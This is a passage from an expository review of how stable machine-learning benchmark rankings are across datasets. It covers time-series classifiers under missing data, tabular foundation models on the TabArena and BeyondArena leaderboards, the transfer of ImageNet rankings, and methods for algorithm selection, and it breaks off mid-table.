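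### Conditions that the benchmark leaves out

Data from a familiar domain can also violate a benchmark's assumptions. Bagnall and colleagues assumed that all series had equal lengths and no missing values, and that the examples were independent. Independence also fails in many tables with groups or dates. In 2024, Middlehurst and colleagues deleted the series with missing values from four of the added datasets, which removed between 5% and 15% of each. A user whose sensor sometimes disconnects can't do this if the incomplete series need labels.

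Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, tested choosing a classifier on data with one pattern of missing values and using it on data with another. They compared three candidates on 64 UCR datasets: nearest neighbours with dynamic time warping, MiniRocket (a fast relative of ROCKET), and a random forest using ten summary features such as the mean and slope. They trained each candidate on complete series and held back a quarter of the training set for validation.

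They then removed between 5% and 30% of the points from the validation and test series, at random positions or as one continuous block, and filled the gaps with straight lines. For each validation set, they selected the candidate with the highest balanced accuracy and measured how far it fell short of the best candidate on the test data. They repeated this with five random splits per dataset.

| Gaps in validation data | Gaps in test data | Mean shortfall from the best candidate (points) | How often the selected candidate was not the best |
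|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered points | Scattered points | 2.06 | 26.9% |
| One block | Scattered points | 3.89 | 38.4% |
| One block | One block | 2.49 | 32.9% |
| Scattered points | One block | 2.93 | 34.3% |

Validating on the wrong pattern of missing data lowered balanced accuracy by 1.14 points on average (95% interval 0.79 to 1.51). Accuracy fell on 49 of the 64 datasets and rose on seven. The loss was practically zero with 5% of points missing and reached 2.46 points at 30%. Most of the loss occurred when the test data had scattered gaps. When the test data had a block missing, the average loss was 0.44 points, which was not significant. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used blocks that could not wrap around from the end of a series to its start, and the overall loss rose to 1.67 points.

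The mismatch changed the selected candidate in 35.5% of comparisons. The new choice was worse in 58.3% of those cases and better in 37.3%. The gaps themselves mattered far more than the choice of classifier. Even the best candidate averaged 81.5% with scattered gaps and 70.4% with a block missing.

This experiment tested selection on validation data rather than a published ranking, but its results partly favour relying on a ranking. MiniRocket was the best candidate in 84.0% of tests with scattered gaps and 69.5% of tests with a block missing, so the top method was the same for both. Validation selected it less often, in 73.5% and 61.4% of cases. When the tests had scattered gaps but the validation data had block gaps, validation sometimes selected one of the other two candidates, which then scored an average of 10.5 points (nearest neighbours) or 14.5 points (random forest) below the best.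 A user who always used MiniRocket might have done as well as one who validated on the wrong kind of gap.

The three candidates are far apart in accuracy, though, so the leader is hard to displace. HC2 and MR-Hydra are much closer, so a change in the pattern of gaps in the data could reverse their order more easily, but choosing the wrong one would probably also sacrifice less accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates under both patterns before choosing one if the gaps in the data encountered in use may differ from those in the validation data.

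## Whether rankings hold on different collections of tables and images

A direct way to test a ranking is to run the same algorithms on a second collection that differs from the first in known ways. The two time series bake-offs share too many datasets for a full test. Researchers have ranked many of the same tabular models on small, randomly split tables and on a broader collection with tables of up to a million rows. For images, one study replaced the content of the standard benchmark but kept its size and class count, while others used smaller datasets with fewer classes.

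### From small tables to a broader collection

TabArena's 51 tables are mostly small or medium-sized. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two have more than 100,000 rows and 29 have fewer than 10,000. The test rows are a random sample of each table, so they come from the same pool as the training rows.

When Erickson and colleagues opened the leaderboard in 2025, tuned neural networks had caught up with gradient-boosted trees, and tabular foundation models did best on small tables. The foundation models of the time could not run on every table. TabPFNv2, for example, was limited to 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and ten classes. Newer foundation models have since taken the top places. In October 2026 the best conventional model ranked 21st of 99 entries. It was RealMLP, a neural network trained and tuned on each table.

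In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a broader collection called BeyondArena. They selected 142 tables from 1,128 candidates, with training sets of 100 to a million rows, and chose the test rows to match how someone would use the predictions. An investigator who searches old transactions for fraud can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop new fraudulent payments needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than the training rows. A grouped split holds out whole groups, such as all the patients of one hospital, to test the model on groups that are not in its training data.

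The study compared 11 models. Three were foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT), which ran as supplied. The other eight were five tree ensembles, two neural networks and a linear model, each tested with default settings, with tuning, and as an ensemble of its tuned versions. The team ranked the models on the whole collection and on 11 overlapping parts of it: four size ranges, three kinds of split, two ranges of width, tables with text, and tables with a column of more than 50 categories.

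Foundation models did best on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and on random splits. On the full collection, they fell behind tuned conventional models on grouped and temporal splits, on tables with more than 100,000 training rows or more than 100 columns, and on tables with many categories. A foundation model was significantly better than every conventional model on half of the 142 tables and matched the best conventional model on another fifth. Conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 42.

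### Missing results above 100,000 rows

Two of the three foundation models did not run on the largest tables. TabPFN-2.6 was not designed for more than 100,000 training rows, and TabDPT would have needed eight million passes through its network for one table with a million rows. For the 22 tables with more than 100,000 training rows, Purucker and colleagues gave both models the scores of a random forest with default settings.

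This substitution can worsen an overall rank considerably. In the October 2026 leaderboard for BeyondArena, the default random forest has an average rank of 32.3 among 41 entries. A model that averaged 16th on the other 120 tables would drop to 18.5 if it took the forest's rank on these 22. The gap between RealMLP (16.0) and TabPFN-2.6 (18.4) is about that size, so filled-in scores alone could produce it.

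However, foundation models do perform poorly on large tables. TabICLv2 and a newer model, TabPFN-3, ran on all 22 large tables and still fell far behind the tuned models. One likely reason is that these tables are larger than those the foundation models were pretrained on. According to Cheng and colleagues, the artificial tables used to pretrain TabICLv2 had at most 60,000 rows.

Large tables also explain some of the foundation models' other weaknesses. When Purucker and colleagues left out the 22 large tables, the foundation models caught up with the conventional ones in several parts of the collection. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the best foundation model's rank on each table from all of the table's properties together.

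| Property of the table | Share with more than 100,000 training rows | Same share among all other tables | Significant once the other properties are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Grouped split | not reported | not reported | Yes |
| Temporal split | 57% | 8% | No |
| More than 100 columns | 35% | 4% | No |
| A column with many categories | 43% | 8% | No |

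The evidence on width is better than the evidence on temporal splits. The percentages imply that the collection has 51 or 52 wide tables, more than 30 of them below the size limit, but only 21 or 23 temporal tables, 12 or 13 of them large. That leaves nine or ten tables for judging temporal splits separately from size, so a real effect of temporal data could easily have gone unnoticed.

The result for grouped data depends partly on how researchers prepare the tables. In some tables, each row has its own label and a column names the row's group, such as the hospital. Purucker and colleagues removed that column to stop models from relying on it. When they left it in, TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially, and more than a quarter of the pairs of models changed order (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.43 with the original ranking).

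They also rescored the models on two grouped tables, using random test rows instead of unseen groups. The rankings from the two kinds of split had a $\tau$ of 0.49 on one table and 0.60 on the other, so about a quarter of model pairs changed order on the first and about a fifth on the second. Size, width and content were identical in each comparison. A ranking from random test rows can therefore mislead someone who needs predictions for a new hospital, though two tables are too few to show how common such changes are.

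### TabPFN-3.5 and the people behind the benchmarks

The company Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026 and reported that it ranked first on both collections. It improved on TabPFN-3 in every part of BeyondArena, but ensembles of tuned neural networks still scored highest on large, grouped and temporal data. For tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal data and beat them on other data. Prior Labs cautions that the confidence intervals are wide for the smaller parts of the collection.

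Two details weaken the evidence that the problem with grouped data has gone. First, the TabPFN models in these tests could use the column that names the group, which departs from BeyondArena's own procedure and had already helped TabPFN-2.6. Second, the company added more grouped, wide and many-category data to its artificial training tables, and the June study had found foundation models weak on these kinds of data. This may well help users with similar data, but BeyondArena is no longer a fresh test of the model because the developers knew the benchmark's results. An independent set of grouped tables would provide more convincing evidence.

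Some of the people who build these benchmarks also build some of the models. Four of the ten people who wrote *Beyond IID* are affiliated with Prior Labs, and two of them, Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter, helped develop TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3. Another of the ten, David Holzmüller, helped develop RealMLP and TabICLv2. Purucker, Holzmüller and Nick Erickson also maintain TabArena. The paper discloses all this, and its main finding, that foundation models lose on large and grouped data, is unfavourable to Prior Labs. The company's own report on TabPFN-3.5 deserves more caution, but readers can check it against a later leaderboard.

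### The same models on both leaderboards

Cheng and colleagues work for Bairong, a company in Beijing, and wrote their report to introduce a new foundation model called TabAbax. They reproduce the October 2026 leaderboards for both collections in full, so the order of the same models can be compared. The next table shows 16 of these models, of which 11 are foundation models and five are conventional ones (RealMLP, TabM, LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost). The conventional models are shown at their best, tuned and combined into ensembles. Brackets show the extent of the error bars, and models are ranked only among these 16.

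| Model | TabArena Elo | Place | BeyondArena Elo | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 (+161/−100) | 1 | 1,429 (+43/−43) | 1 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 (+128/−83) | 2 | 1,289 (+52/−45) | 4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 (+102/−65) | 3 | 1,377 (+40/−36) | 2 |
| TabFM | 1,781 (+102/−98) | 4 | 1,274 (+39/−37) | 5 |
| Causilo | 1,780 (+81/−49) | 5 | 1,329 (+31/−27) | 3 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1,742 (+68/−50) | 6 | 1,246 (+32/−34) | 6 |
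| TabAbax | 1,676 (+74/−58) | 7 | 1,238 (+29/−29) | 7 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 (+61/−45) | 8 | 1,233 (+30/−26) | 8 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,577 (+54/−37) | 9 | 1,176 (+26/−24) | 10 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 (+56/−52) | 10 | 1,170 (+27/−28) | 13 |
| TabDPT-1.3 | 1,517 (+57/−41) | 11 | 1,123 (+30/−31) | 15 |
| RealMLP | 1,476 (+43/−41) | 12 | 1,225 (+27/−21) | 9 |
| TabM | 1,422 (+43/−36) | 13 | 1,172 (+27/−26) | 11 |
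| LightGBM | 1,411 (+27/−26) | 14 | 1,150 (+27/−23) | 14 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 (+37/−36) | 15 | 1,172 (+29/−21) | 12 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 (+29/−29) | 16 | 1,113 (+28/−24) | 16 |

The models rank in largely the same order on both collections. Of the 120 pairs of models, 108 have the same order on both, a $\tau$ of 0.80. The two columns of Elo ratings are not on the same scale, because the leaderboards have different reference models and competitors, but the order can still be compared. Kumo-Tabular, which has overtaken TabPFN-3.5 since September, leads on both collections, although their error bars overlap on BeyondArena.

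Most of the changes are between foundation models and conventional ones. On TabArena, all 11 foundation models rank above all five conventional models. On BeyondArena, eight of these 55 pairs reverse order, and all eight involve TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 or TabDPT-1.3, the three lowest-ranked foundation models. TabPFN-3.5 stays ahead of RealMLP, but its predicted chance of winning on a given table falls from 90% to 71%.

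The clearest reversal is between TabICLv2 and RealMLP. TabICLv2 is 85 points ahead on TabArena and 55 behind on BeyondArena. Missing results do not explain this, because TabICLv2 ran on every table in the June study. If the error bars are 95% intervals and their errors are independent, these gaps are about 2.4 and 3.0 standard errors, in opposite directions. The two gaps differ by about 3.6 standard errors, just above the threshold of 3.5 for a test corrected for all 120 pairs. This is much stronger evidence of a changed ranking than the reversal between HC2 and MR-Hydra.

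Differences in tuning probably do not explain this. TabArena tried 200 random settings for each conventional model and BeyondArena only 25, which should have made RealMLP look worse on BeyondArena. The overall agreement between the leaderboards may be slightly inflated because some tables are probably in both, since BeyondArena reconsidered every table in TabArena.

LimiX-2 is nearly level with the leader on TabArena but 140 points behind it on BeyondArena. Its average rank among the 41 BeyondArena entries is 13.1, but the harmonic mean of its ranks, which rewards first places, is 3.1, better than TabPFN-3.5's 4.2. It must therefore be among the best models on many tables and do very badly on others. The leaderboard includes some partly filled-in entries, and filled-in scores would produce this pattern, but so would real failures on certain kinds of table.

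TabAbax outranks TabICLv2, the model it modifies, on both collections, but its lead is smaller on BeyondArena. It uses better artificial training tables and does more processing of the relations between columns. On regression tables, where the target is a number, it leads by 336 points on TabArena and 127 on BeyondArena, which correspond to winning 87% and 67% of the time. The BeyondArena lead is probably the better guide, because it is based on 44 regression tables and TabArena has only 13.

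### Images with new content at the same scale

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gave the ImageNet ranking a mild test by collecting new, similar photographs of the same classes and running existing networks on them. Accuracy fell, but the order hardly changed. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 best networks moved by more than one place.

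Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much larger change. Like ImageNet, their dataset has 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but none of the classes are in ImageNet. From a huge collection of captioned web images, a language model selected those whose captions best matched each class's definition, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets differ so much that a network could tell which one an image came from with 97% accuracy.

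They then trained nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new images. The best reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, partly because many of the labels are wrong. But all nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine networks, accuracy ratios relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

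Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect, so they could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they set the same number of training attempts for every network in advance and widened the search for settings only if a network failed to train at all. They started from the settings that had worked for each network on ImageNet. Newer networks use more elaborate settings, such as blending pairs of training images, so the result applies to each design together with its usual training method.

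The nine networks also span ten years of progress and a wide range of accuracy, which makes their order easier to reproduce. The order of the closest pairs is less certain. When the team trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, the order held on average, but results from repeated runs overlapped for most of the best networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a later review of evidence on ImageNet, likewise finds that rankings are mostly stable across alternative datasets and scoring methods, but that comparisons finer than rank order depend on the scoring method.

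### Smaller and more specialised image datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reported a less favourable result. They took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83%, and trained them further on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. All six are much smaller than ImageNet and have far fewer classes.

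The table shows how well ImageNet accuracy predicted the new scores among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the expected gain on the new dataset, in points out of 100, for each additional point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
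| Proteins under a microscope | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Land use from satellites | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Only the protein images show a sizeable gain. On the cassava images, a network with 83% accuracy on ImageNet would score about a quarter of a point higher than one with 70%. When all 19 networks are included, scores rise clearly with ImageNet accuracy, so the oldest networks come last. Leaving them out narrows the range of ImageNet accuracy, which by itself lowers a correlation but does not flatten a fitted line. The near-zero slopes are therefore better evidence than the correlations that newer designs brought little benefit.

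On the satellite images there was almost no room for improvement, because every network with more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet scored above 98.5%. There was more room in the public competition on cassava leaves, where the winner's three networks scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% separately and 91.3% combined. The lowest score came from a Transformer, which was not the oldest of the three designs. On the eye images, altering the training pictures in more varied ways raised the score by 0.03 out of a maximum of 1, more than using a newer network did.

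The skin cancer result depends on how the networks are scored. Fang and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve because fewer than 9% of the images show cancer. With plain accuracy, the networks' ranking was closer to their ranking on ImageNet.

### Size, class count or source

The ImageNot study kept ImageNet's scale and 1,000 classes and found the same ranking. The six practical datasets differ from ImageNet in both respects, but Fang and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain why ImageNet accuracy predicted so little on them. Earlier studies had found that ImageNet accuracy predicts results well on other datasets with training sets similar in size to these six. With their own procedure, Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. They suspect that the source of the images matters more, because the earlier datasets, like ImageNet,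 came from the web. ImageNot is consistent with this, since its images also come from the web.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, provide evidence for the other side. They generated 500 convolutional networks at random, all needing about the same amount of computation, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They also cut ImageNet down to 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained all 500 networks again on each version. The table gives the rank correlation between the networks' errors on each dataset and their errors on the full ImageNet, and between their errors on each dataset and their errors on the ImageNet version closest to it in class count.

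| Dataset | Images | Classes | Correlation with full ImageNet | With closest class count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 63,000 | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Coral reefs | 43,000 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Skin lesions | 10,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Natural scenes | 25,000 | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Cracks in concrete | 40,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
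| Power lines | 8,000 | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

Tuggener and colleagues found that, for datasets of power lines and natural scenes, choosing the best network on ImageNet would have been worse than choosing one at random. Matching ImageNet's class count to that of the other dataset raised the average correlation between them from 0.19 to 0.51. Within ImageNet, the ranking on 100 classes was almost the same as on 1,000, but the ranking on two classes was practically unrelated to it. Removing classes also removes images, so they ran a separate control experiment, and they attribute a significant part of the change to the number of classes.

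The best network depth also changed. Deeper networks had slightly lower errors on the full ImageNet (a correlation of −0.21 between depth and error) but clearly higher errors on five classes (0.51).

Class count explains these results better than the source of the images does. The insect photographs come from a museum collection, not from the web, yet they reproduce the ImageNet ranking almost perfectly. CIFAR-10 consists of web photographs of common objects and does not reproduce it at all. Class count doesn't explain everything, because skin lesions and natural scenes have nearly the same number of classes but very different correlations with the ImageNet ranking. The images of concrete add little evidence, since most networks made almost no errors on them.

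CIFAR-10 appears in all three studies with different results, so the choice of networks and the training procedure must matter too. Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when every network was pretrained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt trained from scratch and found the order mostly preserved, but their networks differed widely in quality. Tuggener and colleagues also trained their 500 networks from scratch, but these all needed about the same amount of computation to run, so they were probably closer in quality and their order could change more easily. ImageNet rankings are therefore more reliable for choosing between an old network and a much better new one than for choosing among several modern networks of similar size.

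For that second choice, results on other practical datasets may be more useful. Fang and colleagues compared each network's rank on one of their six datasets with its average accuracy on the other five. On the camera-trap, eye, protein and cassava-leaf datasets, this average agreed with the ranking better than ImageNet accuracy did, although their subjects have little in common. With only six datasets, it is unclear which shared property is responsible.

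## Separating the characteristics and predicting the best algorithm

Small image datasets often have few classes too, so comparing one with ImageNet changes both size and class count. Time series datasets have the same problem. In the UCR archive, CinCECGTorso has long series and a small training set, while ElectricDevices has short series and a large one. If long series often come with few training examples, length is confounded with training-set size, and breaking down results by length can make an effect of size look like an effect of length.

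### How one-at-a-time subgroups mislead

Suppose that, in a collection of 40 datasets, algorithm A is 2 percentage points more accurate than algorithm B on every dataset with a small training set and 2 points less accurate on every dataset with a large one. Series length has no effect on A's lead. The table gives A's average lead in percentage points, with the number of datasets in parentheses.

| | Small training set | Large training set | All sizes |
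|---|---|---|---|
| Short series | +2.0 (4) | −2.0 (16) | −1.2 (20) |
| Long series | +2.0 (16) | −2.0 (4) | +1.2 (20) |
| All lengths | +2.0 (20) | −2.0 (20) | 0.0 (40) |

A researcher who groups the datasets only by length will find that, on average, A wins on long series and loses on short ones. Both averages are correct, but a user who relied on them to choose A for long series with a large training set would lose 2 points.

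Confounding can even make an effect appear reversed. Suppose A does one point worse on long series than on short ones at both training-set sizes, so its leads in the second row are +1 and −3. Its average lead is then +0.2 over all long series and −1.2 over all short ones, so A still appears to do much better on long series.

Comparing datasets that share every other characteristic would solve this, but there are too few of them. The 2024 time series comparison used four groups each for length, training-set size and class count. That gives 64 combinations for 142 datasets, or about two datasets per combination. With two datasets, the difference between two average ranks has a standard error of about 2.4 places. The datasets are also spread unevenly. Even if the three characteristics were unrelated, we would expect about five datasets in the fullest combination and 0.7 in the one with the longest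 series, largest training sets and most classes.

### Meta-regression

A regression can use all the datasets together if we assume that each characteristic has a fairly simple effect. In a meta-regression, each dataset is one observation. Let $D_d$ be A's accuracy minus B's on dataset $d$, which has $n_d$ training examples, series of length $L_d$ and $c_d$ classes. A basic model is

$$D_d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} n_d + \beta_2 \log_{10} L_d + \beta_3 \log_{10} c_d + \varepsilon_d.$$

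Here $\beta_1$ is the change in A's lead when the training set grows tenfold while length and class count stay the same, and $\varepsilon_d$ covers everything the three characteristics don't explain. The model has only four coefficients to estimate, compared with 64 separate averages. Adding the product of $\log_{10} n_d$ and $\log_{10} L_d$ would let the effect of size depend on length. In the invented collection, a regression on both size and length would correctly show no effect of length.

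Separating the effects of two correlated characteristics takes more datasets. If their correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. In the invented collection $r$ is 0.6, so a researcher would need about 1.6 times as many datasets for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.9, the researcher would need more than five times as many. The model adjusts only for the characteristics it includes, so an unmeasured difference between domains can still distort the result.

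Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, modelled the difference between those two methods on 243 two-class tables from OpenML, a public repository. With default settings, the random forest was more accurate on 69% of the tables and led by 2.9 points on average. Their model was

$$D_d = f(n_d,\; p_d,\; p_d/n_d,\; C_d) + \varepsilon_d,$$

where $n_d$ is the number of rows, $p_d$ the number of features and $C_d$ the share of rows in the larger class. The function $f$ was itself a random forest, which can fit curved and combined effects without a formula chosen in advance.

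The number of features mattered most to the random forest's lead over logistic regression, with a rank correlation of 0.33, compared with −0.03 for the number of rows. But when the team grouped the tables by number of rows, the forest's lead seemed to shrink as tables grew. To rule out other differences between tables, they drew samples from a single medical table with 11,183 rows and seven features. The gap between the methods hardly changed between 500 and 10,000 rows. Logistic regression did better with few features, but the random forest overtook it as features were added. The trend across tables may therefore come from something else that varies with the number of rows, though one table isn't enough to confirm this.

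One possible confounder is the ratio of features to rows, which tends to be lower in large tables. No model can fully separate this ratio from the numbers of features and rows. To show each characteristic's effect, Couronné and colleagues changed it for every table, kept the others fixed and averaged the predictions. This can produce impossible tables, such as one with twice as many rows but the same number of features and the same ratio. The researchers warn that confounding may affect these results too.

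The four characteristics also explained only about 15% of the variance in the forest's lead. The lead had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across tables, and the model's typical error in cross-validation was 6.2 points, so a user who knew all four characteristics could predict the lead on a new table only roughly.

### Trees that split where the ranking changes

A meta-regression of this kind compares one pair of algorithms. Eugster, Leisch and Strobl (2010), in *(Psycho-)Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, look for dataset characteristics that change a whole ranking. They use a method from psychology for finding groups of people with different preferences, with datasets in place of people and the algorithms' performance on each dataset in place of a person's preferences.

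Their starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each algorithm $k$ a positive strength $\pi_k$. The probability that $k$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_k + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_k\pi_j}},$$

where $\nu$ controls how often they tie. Without ties, this is the same model as Elo, with $\pi_k = 10^{E_k/400}$.

The procedure fits one set of strengths to all the datasets, then tests whether the strengths vary systematically with any characteristic. If they do, it splits the datasets on the characteristic with the strongest change, at the value that most improves the fit. It repeats this within each part until it finds no further significant change or the parts become too small. Because later splits apply only within one part, the tree can show that a characteristic matters for large datasets but not for small ones.

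Eugster and colleagues tried this with six algorithms on 13 two-class datasets, using 16 characteristics and 100 training samples from each dataset. Their tree first split the datasets at 667 training examples. Above that size, it split on how well a straight boundary separates the classes, and then on the number of variables. On large datasets with well-separated classes, every algorithm did well except single classification trees, which can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps. On large datasets with poorly separated classes and at most two variables, linear discriminant analysis was clearly the worst.

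Below 667 examples, the tree split only on size, and Eugster and colleagues could not explain the resulting rankings. They suggest that size may stand in for differences between the datasets that they had not measured. The same could be true of the first split, at 667 examples. Judging by the usual sizes of these datasets, the six above that split are five artificial problems, such as points arranged in spirals, and a table of Titanic passengers.

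Every split was significant at p < 0.001, but the test treated 1,300 training samples as separate observations when they came from only 13 datasets. Five of the six final groups contain about two datasets' worth of samples, and the sixth about three. At least one of the 16 characteristics will separate almost any two small sets of datasets. The method needs many more datasets before its splits can guide the choice of algorithm for a new problem.

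### Maps of datasets

Kate Smith-Miles and her collaborators plot each dataset as a point on a map and mark the regions where each algorithm does well, a method they call instance space analysis. Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2017) applied it to 235 datasets and ten classifiers in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification*.

They began with 509 candidate characteristics and kept ten that were related to the classifiers' errors but not too closely to one another. If $F$ contains these characteristics and $Y$ the error rates, the map coordinates are $Z = AF$, with the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ chosen to minimise

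$$\lVert F - BZ\rVert^2 + \lVert Y - CZ\rVert^2.$$

The two coordinates keep as much information as possible about both the data and the results. To find an algorithm's footprint, the team then joined neighbouring datasets into triangles and kept the areas that were densely filled with datasets and where the algorithm succeeded on at least 75% of them.

The numbers of rows, features and classes were all candidates, but none was among the ten characteristics they kept. Most of the ten measure how hard the classes are to separate, for example by the training error of a linear classifier or the share of points close to a boundary between classes. Someone with a new problem can calculate these before running any slow method, and they may be more useful than the problem's size for choosing an algorithm.

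The map showed where problems are easy much better than it showed which algorithm to use. The decision-tree learner J48 had an error of at most 20% in a footprint covering 64% of the map, while the same footprint for quadratic discriminant analysis covered only 8.5%. The areas where one algorithm was reliably the best were far smaller. The largest, for random forests, covered 15.9% of the map. No other algorithm had more than 6.5%, and four had none. Even if these areas didn't overlap, they would cover only about a third of the map.

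Muñoz and colleagues conclude that the datasets are too similar to show the algorithms' different strengths. They also generated artificial datasets for chosen points on the map by adjusting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Researchers could use this method to create combinations of characteristics that a collection lacks, which could help with confounding. In a test that aimed to match the characteristics of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the classifiers' error rates differed from those on the real Iris data by 3 points on average. However, the method could not produce datasets for every chosen point, and the features it generates are always continuous numbers.

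Similar maps of other kinds of problem have been more informative. According to MATILDA, the group's website for these analyses, a map of graph-colouring problems has small regions where the algorithm that performs best on average is less suitable than others. However, two problems with similar characteristics need not favour the same algorithm to the same degree. *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces* reports no correlation between distance in characteristics and performance gap for travelling-salesman problems.

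### Whether a model chooses better than the overall leader

Algorithm selection means choosing an algorithm for each new problem from the problem's characteristics. A selector is useful only if it does better than always using the overall leader, and good predictions of each algorithm's error don't guarantee this. Muñoz and colleagues predicted the error of nearest neighbours to within about 4 points, but their predictions for random forests were typically off by about 16 points. Prediction errors that large could easily hide which of two good algorithms is better.

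The most a selector could gain depends on how accurate the best single algorithm is. Bagnall and colleagues published the accuracies of their nine best time series algorithms on all 85 datasets. Choosing the best of the nine for each dataset would have given an average accuracy about 1.1 points higher than always using COTE, and about 15% of that gain comes from one dataset, FaceFour. If COTE took too much computation to run, perfect selection among the other eight would give about 2.6 points more than always using ST, the runner-up. A real selector would achieve only part of either gain, and its wrong choices could lower accuracy by more than its right ones raise it.

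Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, tested selectors on problems unlike their training problems. The selectors chose between algorithms that search for the lowest value of a function instead of learning from labelled examples, but the selection problem is the same. The study used two standard collections of artificial functions, BBOB and CEC, and two sets of practical problems, planning robot movements and drone paths. For each problem, the researchers calculated 62 characteristics from a sample of function values. A random forest used these to predict the scores of eight algorithms, and the selector chose the one with the best predicted score.

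They trained selectors on one collection, tested them on the others, and compared them with always using the algorithm that performed best on average in the training collection. With six variables to optimise, the selectors mostly did no better than this fixed choice. With 24 or 30 variables, selectors trained on the robot problems beat it by about 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but transfer between collections rarely succeeded, and its success depended on how the team prepared the data.

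The selector's largest gain over the fixed choice, up to 0.8, came from training on CEC and testing on the drone problems. The maximum score is 1, so the fixed choice scored at most 0.2 where the gain reached 0.8. The gain was this large partly because the algorithm that led on the artificial functions did very badly on the drone problems.

Many selectors had learned to choose the top-ranked algorithm for most problems. With six variables, those trained on BBOB chose one algorithm 90% of the time, and those trained on the drone problems chose another 96% of the time. The practical problems shared few characteristics with the artificial ones, especially with 30 variables, so the selectors had few relevant examples to learn from.

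When Cenikj and colleagues mixed all four collections for training and testing, every selector beat the fixed choice. This is encouraging for someone whose problem resembles those in the training data. It is also an easier test, because the best algorithm differs between collections, so a selector can gain just by recognising which collection a problem comes from.

Dataset characteristics are more useful in some fields than in others. Gusev and Zaytsev used them to pick small sets of datasets that reproduce a full ranking. Several selection methods beat random picking for time series, but for recommender systems the gain was small and usually not significant.

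Selection rules also go out of date. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 algorithms on 176 tables to find out when neural networks outperform boosted trees. Boosted trees coped better with skewed features and other irregularities, but on many tables the two types performed almost equally well, or lightly tuning the trees mattered more than choosing between them. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN-3.5 have since become available, and on all but the largest tables, a rule that considers only the older methods will often miss the best algorithm. Tuned conventional models still lead on tables with more than 100,000 rows, so the number of rows is still useful for choosing an algorithm.

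### Testing candidates on the new problem

A user with labelled data can test a few candidate algorithms directly by cross-validation. The results reflect all the problem's characteristics together, including those nobody has thought to measure.

Bagnall and colleagues tested how well accuracy on the training data predicts which of two nearest-neighbour methods, MSM or dynamic time warping, will be more accurate on the test data. Across the 85 datasets, it correctly predicted MSM on 53 and dynamic time warping on 15, and was wrong on the other 17 (20%). They concluded that a user can choose accurately between the two methods this way.

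However, always choosing MSM might have worked just as well. It would have been right on 53 to 70 datasets (the same 53, plus any of the 17 on which MSM was really better), while choosing by training accuracy was right on 68. These accuracies were averages over 100 resamples. A user has only one training set, so will probably make more mistakes.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on missing data, always choosing MiniRocket would have found the best candidate more often than choosing by validation did, even when the validation and test data had the same kind of gap.

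Small datasets are the main difficulty. Suppose algorithm A is truly 1 percentage point more accurate than algorithm B, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. If cross-validation tests each of $n$ examples once, the standard error of the measured difference is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$.

| Labelled examples | Standard error (points) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2 | 67% |
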